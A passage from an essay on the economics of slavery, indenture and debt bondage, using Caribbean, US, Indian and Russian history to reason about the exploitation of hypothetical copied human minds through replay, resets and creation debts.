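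### Replaying a decision

The planters Rosenthal studied recorded weights and prices. An operator could record every state a copy passed through, but the record would be of little use if the operator could not interpret it. Neuroscientists are nowhere near reading a person's intentions from the state of individual neurons, and being able to build an emulation would not necessarily make this possible.

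An operator can uncover what a worker is hiding by replaying a decision. Suppose a bookkeeper signs off the accounts at five o'clock. The operator restarts her from one minute earlier and mentions that an auditor will check every line. If she now corrects an entry, the first bookkeeper almost certainly knew about the error and let it pass. No employer has been able to run this test on a human, and it can reveal the kind of hidden knowledge that Dari-Mattiacci thinks forced slave owners to offer rewards.

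Replay works only if the operator can recreate the situation. Files are easy to restore, and so are colleagues who are themselves copies. A phone call with a human client is harder to recreate because the client will remember the first call, and a bridge repair is harder because the bridge has already been changed. Replay would therefore reveal less about the work of copies who dealt with living people or physical things than about the work of copies who used only files.

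### What would still be hard to measure

The quality of some work becomes clear only years later. A lawyer may draft a contract with a gap that nobody notices until the parties have a dispute. The operator could run the lawyer ten times to get ten contracts, but someone would still have to judge which is best. Other copies of her could review them, but they would tend to miss whatever she missed. If three unrelated reviewers each overlook a flaw 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will overlook it less than 1 percent of the time. Three copies of one reviewer might all overlook it nearly 20 percent of the time, because they share the same training. Reviewers from different templates would help, though the operator would have to own or rent them.

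Measuring one thing also encourages people to neglect another. A planter who weighed baskets had to check them for dirt and leaves, and Barzel observes that anyone who monitors output has to check its quality separately. An operator who timed bookkeepers would get fast accounts but would need a second test to keep them accurate, and a good bookkeeper usually knows many ways to be unhelpful that no test covers. For example, she might see that a client is about to go bankrupt and not mention it because nobody asked.

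Comparison also fails for one-off decisions, such as a strategist's choice of a merger or a diplomat's only chance at a treaty. A supervisor can use duplicates to learn that most copies of a mind would have chosen differently, but not who would have been right.

Routine bookkeeping, translation and software with good automatic tests could therefore become for copies what cotton picking was for slaves, work that is easy to measure and supervise. Contract law, diplomacy and long-range research would remain closer to the craftsman's trade, where work is harder to measure. Barzel argued that slavery lasted only in jobs where an owner could get more from a person, after paying for policing, than a free worker would produce. Cheaper measurement would let many skilled office jobs meet that condition for the first time, unless it improved the work of free copies just as much.

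Full monitoring would also take away what the carpenter used to buy his freedom. A bookkeeper whose operator can see everything cannot bargain with hidden effort or make herself look less valuable than she is. Freeing one copy might still cost an operator very little, since the template remains and another copy can use the same hardware. An operator could therefore cheaply reward work that nobody can judge at the time, for example by promising freedom to one lawyer in every thousand whose contracts held up for ten years. But a freed lawyer could copy herself and soon run ten thousand free lawyers with the same skills as the operator's own, at a lower price, so the operator would probably free her only if she gave up the right to make copies.

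## The cost of replacing a worker: Caribbean and United States plantations

How hard an owner drove people depended partly on what it would cost to replace them. Caribbean sugar planters could buy adults off slave ships year after year. Planters on the North American mainland also bought from the ships, but by 1740 most of the people they enslaved had been born there, and by the 1850s nearly all had.

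### Arrivals and survivors

Slave ships left Africa with about 12.5 million people and landed 10.7 million of them in the Americas (Eltis 2007, *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*). About 2.3 million landed in the British Caribbean, almost half of them in Jamaica (Statista). North America's share was below 4 percent (Eltis and Richardson 2022, *Major regions where captives disembarked*). *How Many Africans Were Really Taken to the U.S*, from America's Black Holocaust Museum, puts the number at 388,000, or about 450,000 including people who came by way of the Caribbean.

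| | British Caribbean | Mainland North America |
|---|---|---|
| Africans landed | 2.3 million | 450,000 |
| Enslaved people near the end of slavery | about 665,000 (1834) | about 3.95 million (1860) |
| Enslaved people for every 100 Africans landed | 29 | about 880 |

The gap of thirty to one is too large to be explained by re-exports, although merchants did ship some of the Africans who landed in Jamaica on to Spanish colonies, which makes the Caribbean loss somewhat smaller than the table implies. In *A Tale of Two Plantations*, the historian Richard Dunn compares Jamaica with Virginia, which took in about 101,000 Africans before it stopped the trade in 1778. Jamaica took in several times as many, yet by 1807 it had fewer enslaved people than Virginia, 355,000 compared with 380,000.

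In the decades before the Civil War, births raised the enslaved population of the United States by about 25 percent every ten years. In the Caribbean, deaths commonly exceeded births by enough to cut the enslaved population by 20 percent every ten years. The loss was faster in Jamaica in the first quarter of the eighteenth century, when Sheridan (1983) puts it at 3.6 percent a year. At that rate a population halves in 19 years. By Sheridan's figures, planters needed 575,000 new workers to add 250,000 to the island's population.

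It is tempting to read the American growth as a sign of decent treatment, and some historians have. The infant deaths make that very hard to believe. Nobody recorded births and deaths across the United States before the twentieth century, so older estimates relied on a few plantations' books or on extrapolation from other ages. McDevitt-Irwin, in *US Infant Mortality under Slavery and after Emancipation*, found a way around this by counting boys and girls. Boys are likelier than girls to die in infancy, so a population that loses many babies ends up with more girls. European countries that kept good records supply the relationship:

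infant deaths per 100 births = (G + 4.95)/0.224

G is the percentage by which girls under five outnumber boys. Among Black children in the 1850 census, G was 1.92, which gives about 307 deaths per thousand births. Among white children, boys outnumbered girls by 3.47 percent, which gives 66 per thousand. By 1870, five years after emancipation, the rate among Black children was about 200 per thousand.

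The method assumes that every group has the same ratio of boys to girls at birth. Today Black American mothers have 1,036 boys for every 1,000 girls, compared with 1,055 for white mothers. McDevitt-Irwin attributes the difference to the mothers' health. If it had some other cause and already existed in 1850, the formula would count some boys who were never born as infant deaths, and the infant mortality rates would be nearer 244 per thousand in 1850 and 137 in 1870. Either way, infant mortality fell by about 107 per thousand once the mothers were free.

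The enslaved population of the United States grew because women had so many children that births exceeded deaths, even with an appalling death rate. Richard Steckel, in *A Dreadful Childhood* (1985), traced the harm to children back to pregnancy, when women kept planting, hoeing and harvesting. Soon after birth, babies got starchy food prepared in dirty conditions. Children and Youth in History's *Childhood and Transatlantic Slavery* notes that owners showed surprisingly little concern for the health or diet of pregnant women, although the child would legally belong to them.

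### Buying adults or raising children

The usual explanation for the Caribbean losses is that replacing workers cost less than keeping them alive. In 1751 a planter in Antigua told John Newton, then the captain of a slave ship, that it was cheaper to work people to death and replace them than to treat them well. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* repeats the story and adds that on some Antiguan estates few people lived longer than nine years. Newton published this secondhand account 37 years later, in 1788, while campaigning against the slave trade, but the arithmetic is plausible. Sheridan also found that raising a child in Jamaica cost more than buying an adult. Khan (2022) reports a similar comparison by the historian Philip Curtin, in which raising a child to the age of 14 cost much more than buying a captive in Africa. Captors could sell cheaply because other people had fed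 the captive through childhood.

Suppose a child costs an owner 15 a year, after subtracting the value of any small jobs, and starts full work at 12. If money costs 10 percent a year, the total by then is

15 × (1.1¹² − 1)/0.1 ≈ 321

The owner waits so long for the child to start work that interest turns the 15 spent in the first year into 43.

Some children died before then, and their upkeep counts toward the cost of those who lived. If half die just before they start work, each survivor has cost the owner 642. That figure is too high, because most of the children who died did so young, before the owner had spent much on them. If three of every ten children die in their first year, two die at six, and five live, each survivor costs 428.

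| Interest rate | Every child lives | Half die, mostly young | Half die just before starting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 239 | 309 | 478 |
| 10% | 321 | 428 | 642 |
| 15% | 435 | 598 | 870 |

Perhaps a third of newly arrived Africans also died within a year or so of landing, mostly from diseases new to them, in a period planters called "seasoning". At 300 per adult, each survivor therefore cost 450. On the middle column's figures, buying was cheaper than raising only if an adult cost less than about 206 at 5 percent interest, 286 at 10 percent, or 399 at 15 percent. At any of these rates, an owner would buy at 200 and raise children at 450. At 300, the choice would depend on the interest rate he paid.

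This fits Hanson's point that high interest rates usually made raising enslaved children a bad investment. His account of the American exception is weaker. On Overcoming Bias he attributes it to low interest rates, a long peace, and the ban on importing slaves, which gave owners a strong reason to maintain the enslaved population. But births exceeded deaths among enslaved people in Virginia and Maryland by about 1710, almost a century before the ban.

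In the British Caribbean, a one-year-old sold for 5 to 10 percent of the price of a grown man, about the same proportion as in the United States. Buyers would not have paid for a baby if raising the child were certain to cost more than buying a man from the next slave ship. Caribbean planters therefore seem to have expected a small profit from a child who was already alive, and probably welcomed births, but they were much less willing to give up a pregnant woman's work in the cane fields.

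People made these calculations about children, and the surviving papers record little beyond what the calculations required. From 1817, owners in Jamaica had to file a return every three years listing births and deaths. They often left out babies who were born and died between returns. These omissions barely affect estimates of population growth, because the missing births and deaths cancel out, but they hide the pregnancies, the children and the losses. Account books included the value of a woman's lost days in the field, but not what it was like for her to bury three children or to fear having a fourth.

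### What sugar did

Price cannot be the whole explanation, because planters who faced similar prices got very different results with different crops. Eltis estimates that well over two-thirds of the Africans whom the main slave-trading powers carried across the Atlantic were put to work in sugar. In the United States, the share of enslaved people working in sugar never exceeded about 6 percent, and nearly all of them were in southern Louisiana.

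Louisiana allows a fairly clean comparison because its sugar planters bought people from Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas rather than from Africa. The 13 main sugar parishes had 73,829 enslaved people in 1850, and planters brought in an estimated 26,970 more over the next ten years. If births had matched deaths, about 100,800 enslaved people would have lived there in 1860. The census counted 87,340, which is 13 percent fewer. Over the same decade, the enslaved population of the whole country grew by 23 percent. The estimate of arrivals rests on incomplete ship manifests and a slave trader's letters, so it could be quite inaccurate. But births would have kept pace with deaths only if the estimate were twice the true number, and even that would be a poor result by American standards.

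The work explains much of this. Cut cane spoils quickly, so from October to January the mills ran day and night and the field hands had to keep up. In the 1840s witnesses told the US Treasury that the boiling season meant about seventy 18-hour days. Sugar planters wanted strong men for this, and two-thirds of the people they bought were male, while the traders who supplied cotton planters brought roughly equal numbers of men and women.

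About 44 percent of the sugar parishes' shortfall came from extra deaths among people over ten, and the rest from a shortage of children. Two-fifths of that shortage arose because there were too few women, and the rest because the women had fewer babies or lost more of them.

Several other explanations for low birth rates fit the Louisiana evidence poorly. Malaria was about as bad in the western cotton parishes as in the sugar parishes, but the cotton parishes had 1,226 children under ten for every 1,000 women of childbearing age, compared with 922 in the sugar parishes. Fogel and Engerman thought that Caribbean births were low partly because African mothers breastfed for two years or more, which delays the next pregnancy. But mothers in Louisiana's sugar parishes were American-born and still had few children.

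Food is harder to rule out. Burnard, Panza and Williamson (2017), in *The Social Implications of Sugar*, found extremely high living costs and a very low standard of living for enslaved Jamaicans around 1774. Fogel and Engerman argued that enslaved Americans were well fed, based on several large samples in which men averaged 67 inches, tall for the time. But those samples were made up of men whom traders had picked for sale, men whom owners had freed, and army recruits. A list of shirt sizes for 55 field hands in South Carolina, a tiny sample but one not selected for height, gives an average of 64.6 inches.

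Louisiana also shows that a high replacement cost gives workers only limited protection. Suppose driving a man harder wears him out in ten years instead of twenty. At 8 percent interest, an owner who pays 1,000 for each man spends the equivalent of about 102 a year if each lasts twenty years, or 149 if each lasts ten. Driving him harder is profitable if it brings in more than about 47 extra a year. If a man costs only 300, the threshold falls to about 14. A higher price therefore protects people only against overwork that brings in less than it costs. Louisiana's sugar planters paid American prices, well above what captives cost on the African coast, and evidently the extra sugar still covered the cost.

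### After the trade bans

In 1807 the British Parliament and the US Congress both passed laws against the Atlantic slave trade. If replacement cost determined how owners treated enslaved people, prices should then have risen, conditions should have improved, and births should have caught up with deaths.

Prices are the least clear evidence in this test. Eltis notes that slave prices had reached record levels when governments suppressed the trade to Brazil around 1850. Restricted supply should raise prices, but demand for Brazilian coffee was also booming. In the British islands, sugar prices fell after 1815, which made each worker less valuable just as workers became harder to replace.

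The evidence on births and deaths is better. In Jamaica deaths exceeded births by a widening margin between 1817 and 1832. Some historians have concluded that owners were working people harder, which would help to explain the great uprising of 1831, but the Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* summarizes a study that attributes the gap to the island's changing age structure. The slave trade had brought mostly young adults, and after 1808 no more arrived. As the last of them grew old, they died in larger numbers and had no more children, while the Jamaica-born population had begun to replace itself.

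A population can shrink faster even if no one is worked harder. Suppose an estate has 1,000 people, of whom 650 were born in Jamaica and 350 in Africa. The Jamaica-born group grows by 5 a year. In 1817 the African-born are mostly in their thirties and 9 of them die each year, so the estate loses 4 people a year. By 1832 fewer than 200 of the African-born are left, mostly in their fifties, and 12 die each year, so the estate loses 7 people a year.

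Barbados went through the change earlier. By 1807 only a tenth of its enslaved people were African-born, and in 1817 it had 84 men for every 100 women. Births exceeded deaths there in the 1810s even though the island still grew little but sugar. This suggests that growing sugar was not enough to keep deaths above births, and that planters also had to be able to keep buying men.

Much of the bans' effect on births and deaths did not depend on better treatment. Once ships stopped bringing in young men, the numbers of men and women evened out, and more people had grown up with the local diseases. Many Jamaican slaveholders favored better food and lighter treatment in the hope of more births, but it is hard to tell how much this helped, since the changes in sex ratio and birthplace worked in the same direction. I would put more weight on those changes, because Barbados had them first and its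 population grew first. In Louisiana, where slaveholders kept buying people, the losses continued.

### When replacement costs nothing

A replacement copy has no childhood and arrives already trained. The owner who compared 428 for a child with 300 for a captive would compare both with the cost of loading a file, perhaps a few cents. If a worker costs nothing to replace, driving her harder is profitable whenever it brings in any extra income.

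An operator running a copied bookkeeper can make the same kind of calculation as the Antigua planter. At a comfortable pace, the bookkeeper does 100 units of work a day indefinitely. At a brutal pace, she does 130 on the first day and 5 fewer each day after that as she tires. The operator can reset her to a rested state at any time, but then loses some output while bringing her up to date on the accounts.

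| Output lost at each reset | Best time to reset | Average daily output at the brutal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | After 4 days | 112.5 |
| 90 | After 6 days | 102.5 |
| 120 | After 7 days | 97.9 |

In the first two rows, the operator does better with the brutal pace. The bookkeeper wakes rested, works four or six miserable days, and wakes rested again with no memory of them. This could go on for years. In the last row, the operator does better with the comfortable pace, because the bookkeeper's knowledge of the accounts is too valuable to erase so often.

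The copy's main protection is therefore the loss a reset would cause the operator. That loss would be large for a project manager halfway through building a bridge or a therapist whose patients expect to be remembered, but small for anyone whose work comes in separate pieces, such as a translator of instruction manuals. An operator who wanted the freedom to reset would have good reason to divide work into small pieces and keep careful notes, so that a fresh copy could take over in minutes. Companies like good notes anyway, but here they would also remove the reason to treat a worker well.

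Tired workers make mistakes, which the operator would also want to avoid, but this requires only that the copy be rested while she works. A planter had to give an exhausted man food and sleep, but an operator can instead restore the copy to a version saved when she was rested.

### The template becomes the valuable asset

The price formula depends partly on how many working years a worker has left. That number matters a great deal for the template but hardly at all for one copy, since another copy can continue the same work. Suppose 100,000 copies of a tax specialist each bring in $15 a year and cost $10 to run and supervise. Together they clear $500,000 a year, which at 10 percent interest is worth $5 million for as long as the template stays useful. Losing every saved file of the specialist would cost the operator that $5 million, while losing one copy would interrupt a task and cost a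 few cents.

Anyone who bought a copy of a mind could make more copies from it, unless the hardware or the law prevented this, so operators would presumably keep the file and rent out copies' time. There would then be no equivalent of the New Orleans slave market, where a young man's price depended on his health.

Operators would go back to raising workers only when making templates. Suppose it takes five years to turn a scanned accountant into the tax specialist. During those years the trainee would matter more to the operator than any working copy, because whatever happened to her would affect every copy. If she came out of training so unhappy that she worked 1 percent worse, the operator would lose 15 cents a year on each copy, or $15,000 a year in all. At 10 percent interest that loss comes to $150,000, so it would be worth spending a lot to keep her well.

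Restoring an earlier copy of the trainee might be worth even more. The operator could save her every month and, if she began to struggle in the fourth year, restart her from the third and change the curriculum. The operator would lose some months of training because of her distress. Caring for her and discarding her would both protect the operator's investment, and the operator would usually choose whichever was cheaper.

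Templates would also lose value in two ways that planters would have recognized. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a mind might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, so training would be worth investing in only for copies saved before some critical age. Skills also go out of date. A tax specialist saved in one year does not know the next year's law, so at least one line of copies has to keep living and learning. The operator would choose which running copy becomes the new template, and the others would end or go back to an earlier state. This would let the operator offer a reward that no planter could, because all later copies would remember the life of the copy who did best.

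### Would a ban on new copies help?

An obvious remedy suggested by the trade bans is to make replacement expensive again by forbidding operators to start new copies of an unwilling mind. An operator who could not replace a worker would have reason to look after her, as some Jamaican planters did after 1808.

The ban would have to cover resets too. If it limited only how many copies could run at once, the operator in the table above could keep restarting the same bookkeeper every four days without exceeding the limit. Under a complete ban, the operator would still have a strong reason never to let her stop, even if she asked to retire. Enslaved Jamaicans grew old and died, and younger people took their place, but a copy who did not age and could not be replaced might be the last bookkeeper the operator ever gets.

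Enforcement would also be harder than it was at sea. In the 1820s, after Britain and the United States had both banned the slave trade, ships still carried more than 80,000 people a year from Africa. By Eltis's account, Britain was spending a tenth of its naval resources on suppressing the trade by the 1840s, and navies captured nearly 2,000 ships after 1808, only 544 of them with captives aboard. The trade ended only when the governments of Brazil and Cuba, where the ships were landing, turned against it. Smuggling a copy takes no ship, harbor or food for the voyage, so enforcement would depend mainly on the governments of the places with the computers.

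### Why deaths would mislead

Historians of slavery use deaths, births and children's heights because these are often the only evidence of how people lived. They still have to interpret these measures carefully. For example, the enslaved population of the United States grew by a quarter every ten years even though nearly a third of its babies died. For copies, the same measures could be actively misleading.

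The number of deletions can be a misleading measure of how badly an operator treats its copies. One operator might run a million copies a day, each for a pleasant hour, and delete them all with their sincere agreement, which adds up to 365 million deletions a year. Another might run a thousand copies in constant pain at a thousand times human speed and never delete one. Each year, those copies would together experience a million years of pain.

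Historians can infer hunger and labor from worn joints and the remains of stunted children centuries later, but Hanson noted that someone could torture an upload without leaving any physical trace. Resetting the upload would also erase its memory of the torture. In 1783 a Jamaican parish court had both of a woman named Priscilla's ears cut off because she had run away, and its session book still records the punishment. If she had been a copy, the operator could have restored her to her state the day before, and she would have had no memory of it to report.

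The operator's own logs would be the best remaining source. We could learn far more from each copy's running time, speed and resets, and its state just before each reset, than from a count of deletions. Somebody other than the operator would need to keep a set, because wiping a week of logs might hide more experience than there was in all of Jamaica, far more than the one life a slaveholder hid by leaving a baby off the return.

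## Indenture, debt bondage and self-sale

People entered unfree labor by contract as well as by capture and purchase. Before Maryland planters turned mainly to enslaved Africans, they relied on servants from England, most of whom had signed a contract to come. Estates there in the late 1670s listed nearly four such servants for every enslaved person.

### Paying for a passage with years of work

Indenture appeared in Virginia by 1620 as a way to lend poor people the fare to the colony. The passage cost £6, and Galenson (1984), in *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas*, estimates that an unskilled English laborer earned £10 to £15 a year. Few young laborers could save that much, and a lender would have had trouble collecting from a debtor across the Atlantic. So the servant signed a contract with a merchant, who shipped him over and sold the contract to a planter. The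 planter fed and housed him until the term ended, then gave him "freedom dues" set by colonial law.

Unlike a borrower, who can end a debt by repaying it, an indentured servant had no right to buy out the rest of his term. His master could sell the remaining term to someone else. Servants could not normally marry, and a servant who ran away usually had to serve some multiple of the time he was gone. A woman who had a child served longer to make up for the work she missed.

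Since the fare was the same for everyone, every servant owed about the same amount, and those who could earn less for a master took longer to repay it. Galenson (1981), in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*, tested this on about 2,000 contracts registered in London between 1718 and 1759 by servants under 21. Assuming a delivery cost of £10 per servant and an interest rate of 10 percent a year, he inferred from the contracts how much each kind of servant earned above his keep. He used the slave-price formula, but with the price fixed and the number of years allowed to vary.

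| Servant | Yearly earnings above keep | Years needed to repay £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15, no trade | £2.01 | 7.2 |
| Aged 15, with a trade | £2.39 | 5.7 |
| Aged 20, no trade | £2.71 | 4.8 |
| Aged 20, with a trade | £5.78 | 2.0 |

Skilled 20-year-olds could have cleared the debt in two years, but contracts under four years were rare. They served more than four years and took the value of the extra work as a salary, which averaged about £3 a year.

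The earnings in the table come from the contracts, so they cannot show that the bargain was fair. Auction prices are better evidence, though records survive from only two ships. In Virginia and Barbados around 1637, the typical servant, man or woman, sold for 500 pounds of tobacco. Two free passengers on the Virginia ship had each paid 450 for the voyage, so the merchants seem to have made little profit.

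Servants had some bargaining power before they signed. Those who agreed to go to the West Indies, where the work was worse and more people died, got shorter terms than those bound for the mainland. In 1675 the Barbados assembly complained to the king that it could hardly get English servants any more because it had no land left to give them when their terms ended.

Enslaved Africans gradually replaced servants in the fields, and in the early nineteenth century Europeans stopped using indenture to reach the United States. Galenson links the end of indenture to cheaper fares and migrants' greater savings. In *The End of European Immigrant Servitude in the United States*, Grubb (1994) tested and rejected several explanations, including falling fares. He concluded that better ways to finance the trip had replaced servitude. By then many Europeans had relatives in America who could send the money.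 On either account, people seem to have stopped signing these contracts once they could pay another way.

### The Indian indenture trade

After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, sugar planters faced higher wages and brought in workers from India. Hui and Kambhampati (2024) describe the terms in *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century*. Workers got a fixed wage of 8 to 20 shillings a month, housing, food to cook and a promised passage home, but could not change employers. About two million Indians emigrated to the colonies between 1834 and 1917. Persaud (2019) writes in *Escaping Local Risk by Entering Indentureship* that over a million Indians went abroad under indenture.

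Indenture offered a fixed wage overseas, which insured workers against a bad year at home. Using about 250,000 individual records, Persaud (2017), in *Why sell oneself into (temporary) slavery?*, found that districts with more volatile conditions sent more people, and that people from those districts were less likely to return. According to Hui and Kambhampati (2021), in *Between unfreedoms*, only about a third of all indentured workers went back, even though the return passage was subsidized.

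This is decent evidence that many signers expected to do better under indenture than at home. It doesn't show that the terms were good, and Robert Peel, the former prime minister, called indenture "a situation very little removed from that of slavery." Colonial governments also subsidized the recruiting, partly to weaken the bargaining position of the freed people already living in the colonies. *The Economist* praised the competition as a moral benefit to them. The freed people were not party to the contracts, and studies of why Indians agreed to go don't measure their loss.

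### Debts that nobody expects to end

Debt bondage also starts with an advance, but it has no end date. In the mid-1970s, a rural laborer in India could find paid work for about 215 days a year. For the rest of the year, landless families borrowed to eat, often from a landlord who required them to work at his next harvest. *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (Genicot 2001) cites a survey of ten Indian states in which 63 percent of bonded laborers had no land. About 55 percent of their loans paid for basic needs such as food, clothes and medicine, and about a quarter paid for weddings, funerals and other ceremonies.

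A landlord can maintain such a debt through bookkeeping alone. Suppose a family needs 50 a year to live on. If the landlord pays 50 in wages, the family owes nothing. If he pays 40, lends the other 10 each year at 20 percent interest, and lets the balance grow, the family lives on the same amount but owes about 260 after ten years.

The historians and economists whom Genicot cites found that laborers counted the loans as part of their income, and that landlords wanted a claim on the family's labor rather than repayment. In an earlier model by the economist Amit Bhaduri, a landlord may reject better farming methods because a tenant who grows more will borrow less.

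Bonded labor in India is hard to reconcile with the idea that coercion comes from labor scarcity, since the country had plenty of poor, landless workers. Part of the explanation is that demand for labor peaks at harvest. A landlord with more applicants than he needs in the dry season may be short of workers a few months later, and an advance secures them cheaply. Stanziani, in *Bondage*, attributes bondage in Russia, Europe and the Indian Ocean to economic growth that needed a great deal of labor everywhere at once, rather than to a simple shortage of people.

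The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor in 2021. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an earlier ILO figure of 12.3 million, from the 2000s, but the agency has changed how it counts, so the two figures are hard to compare. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that about 0.3 percent of the world's population was in slavery, mostly in debt bondage.

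### How banning a choice can help the people who make it

A ban on bondage need not take away poor laborers' best option, even if they choose bondage. Genicot shows why, using a model of a village with both a landlord and ordinary lenders.

Suppose a laborer earns 200 at harvest and nothing in the lean season. A bank lends him 95 in the lean season at 11 percent. He repays about 105 at harvest, so he has about 95 to live on in each season. He owns nothing the bank could seize. He repays because a defaulter gets no more loans, and without a loan he would starve in the next lean season.

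Now a landlord offers to support any laborer at 88 a season in return for his harvest work. This lets a laborer borrow from the bank, keep the whole 200 instead of repaying, and go to the landlord the next year. He gives up about 7 in every later season but gains 105 immediately, which is worth it in the model. The bank expects this and won't lend to him. Without a loan, 88 is better than nothing, so he accepts bondage.

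The landlord could pay nearly 95, but he only has to offer enough to tempt the laborer to default. If the government bans bondage and enforces the ban, a laborer who defaults can no longer turn to the landlord. The bank can then lend again, and the laborer goes back to living on 95, a gain of about 8 percent. Genicot reports that bondage lowers the laborer's lifetime utility by 137 percent in this example, but that percentage depends on an arbitrary scale, so the 8 percent is more informative.

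A ban doesn't always help. If harvest wages are so low that banks would refuse the loan anyway, bondage is the only insurance available and a ban removes it. The result also depends on the landlord keeping his offer open to defaulters on the same terms. If everyone knew he would leave a defaulter with only the bare minimum, borrowers would fear default again and the bank could lend. But Genicot points out that a landlord who can bribe borrowers to default doesn't need to commit to those terms. Banks know he would pay the bribe, so they don't lend and he never has to pay it.

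Offering cheap loans without banning bondage could also fail, because the landlord can improve his terms slightly until borrowers default again. This result comes from a model, not from a study of what happened after a ban. Genicot notes that where governments enforced bans loosely, many freed laborers went back to their masters. The model also predicts this when lenders have no reason to expect the ban to last, though defenders of voluntary bondage read it as proof that the laborers preferred bondage.

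### The debtor and the slave

Barzel worked out when a debtor and a slave would live identically. Suppose a man working at his limit produces 100 a year and needs 40 to stay alive and keep working. If he has to pay a creditor 60 a year, he must work at his limit and live on 40. An owner who could supervise him at no cost would demand the same work and leave him the same 40. In that case, Barzel says, it makes no difference whether we call him a free man or a slave.

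The two differ in practice because supervision is expensive. Barzel thought under the law of the time nobody could borrow that much and stay free, so a wide gap separated even the poorest free worker from a slave. His comparison also covers only work and consumption. A creditor who collects 60 a year has no obvious right to decide whom the debtor marries or where his children live.

### Selling oneself

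Some people, often hungry ones, sold themselves into slavery without first going into debt. Roman law recognized the enslavement of a free adult who let himself be sold in order to share the price.

In early modern Russia, according to the historian Richard Hellie, most slaves were Russians who had sold themselves, usually because they were hungry or destitute. By the sixteenth century, the common route into slavery was a one-year loan. The borrower worked instead of paying interest and became a slave if he could not repay the principal, as most could not. In the 1590s the government took away the right to repay and bound these people until their owner died.

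In the decade before the American Civil War, at least six states passed laws letting free Black people become slaves voluntarily. Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave the state or be sold, so consent there meant very little. India's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to poverty in 1982, saying that any factor that leaves a person with only one course of action may count as force.

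In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman thinks this sort of objection misses the point, because it implies that slavery would be fine if the consent were real. Several respected thinkers accepted that conclusion. John Locke thought people could sell themselves into "drudgery" as long as the master could not kill them at will, and in 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery.

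Ellerman argues that nobody can carry out a contract to sell himself, however sincerely he signs it. A man who sells a horse can hand it over and have no more to do with it, but a man who sells himself still has to keep deciding to obey. If his master orders him to commit a robbery and he does it, the courts will hold both of them responsible. American courts treated enslaved people as persons in this way when they committed a crime, but as things when they tried to make a contract. In Ellerman's view, the contract is void because it gives a person the legal status of a thing while he remains a person in fact.

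This argument is better than one based on doubtful consent, since it would protect even a contented slave. But it also seems to rule out ordinary employment. An employee also goes on making decisions while obeying a boss, and Ellerman quotes a writer who says that any decisive argument against voluntary slavery would also condemn the employment contract. Most people will want to keep employment, and they could reply that the right to quit keeps an employee's legal status roughly in line with the facts.

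Copyable minds challenge Ellerman's factual claim that people cannot transfer their judgment and responsibility to someone else. He traces the claim to the Protestant idea that nobody can believe on another's behalf, and to Spinoza's remark that no influence, however strong, had ever made one man's understanding another's. An operator who could rewrite a copy's values would come closer to doing this than any priest or slaveholder. But the rewritten copy would still weigh things up and act, and could still be blamed for a robbery. Rewriting would therefore change which person the operator owned, without making the copy an instrument like a horse.

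### Copies that wake up in debt

In 1673 the jurist Samuel von Pufendorf defended hereditary slavery as a kind of debt. He argued that an enslaved woman's baby ate the master's food for years before doing useful work, and that a lifetime's labor would hardly exceed the value of that upkeep. An operator could similarly argue that a copy owes for its scan, its training and its hardware from the moment it starts running.

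Suppose a copy starts life owing $100 at 10 percent interest and has $8 a year left after running costs. The first year's interest is $10, so after she pays everything she has, she owes $102. After t years she owes

80 + 20 × 1.1^t

which comes to $132 after 10 years and $215 after 20. She has never missed a payment she could afford. The largest debt that $8 a year could support at this interest rate is 8/0.10, or $80, and every dollar above that compounds against her.

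| Left after running costs | Owed after 10 years | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $132 | Never |
| $10 | $100 | Never |
| $11 | $84 | 25 |
| $15 | $20 | 12 |

Colonial servants became free because they earned £2 to £6 a year above their keep, while interest on a £10 debt was £1 a year. Copies near subsistence earn little more than their keep, so small changes in what they earn or pay can decide whether they are ever free. At 7 percent interest instead of 10, the copy with $8 would pay off its debt in 31 years.

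Most debts for creation should be tiny because many copies would share the cost of training. A debt of $100 is plausible for a rare specialty with perhaps a thousand copies. The operator who lent the money could make this debt impossible to repay by starting more copies and driving down the wage. Suppose the first thousand copies each clear $15 a year at first and expect to finish repaying in 12 years. If the operator then starts ten thousand more and the wage falls until each clears $8, none of the first thousand will ever finish, because $8 a year doesn't cover the interest.

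An operator that also rents out the hardware can keep a copy in debt even more simply, by raising the rent. Suppose a copy earns $20 a year and owes $10 a year in interest. If the operator charges the $10 that the hardware costs to run, the copy can just cover the interest. If the operator charges $12, the copy can pay only $8, and its debt grows. The operator collects $20 either way, just as the Indian family ate the same whether the landlord called the last 10 a wage or a loan. A regulator who checked the interest rate would find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to check whether the copy can move to other hardware and take the debt with it.

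Hanson prefers debt to ownership partly because he expects it to leave copies better motivated, but debt motivates only workers who can expect to pay it off. A copy clearing $8 gains nothing by clearing $9, because the creditor takes the extra dollar and the debt still grows. She also couldn't retire by running slowly, as a free copy could on 20 cents of savings, because interest accrues at the same rate however slowly she runs.

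She might be able to pay off the debt by copying herself. If she made nine copies and all ten worked to repay the single debt, they would pay $80 a year and finish during the second year. But if the law said that each copy inherits the whole debt, the creditor would hold claims worth $1,000 for a loan of $100. Nobody has had to decide between these rules for human debtors, because a borrower's child is a different person. The choice might matter more to copies than the interest rate does.

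A government could cancel whatever a copy still owed after, say, seven years. No sensible lender would then advance more than about $39 to a copy that could pay $8 a year. That would protect copies from debts they could never repay, but investors would stop paying for training that costs more than a copy can repay in seven years.

Genicot's mechanism suggests a further reason to ban contracts that bind a copy to one operator. Hanson expects lenders to refuse a whole family of copies if one member defaults on purpose. This threat works only if defaulters have nowhere else to go. An operator who offered them hardware in return for permanent service would weaken the threat, and honest lenders might stop lending to copies at all. If copies earned so little after expenses that nobody would lend to them anyway, a ban would not have this benefit.

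### One signature, or one theft

Every indentured servant had to be persuaded separately. More than a million Indians signed or put their mark on a contract over about eighty years, and the terms had to be good enough for the last recruit the planters needed, not just the most desperate. The Atlantic slave trade needed wars in Africa and a fleet of ships.

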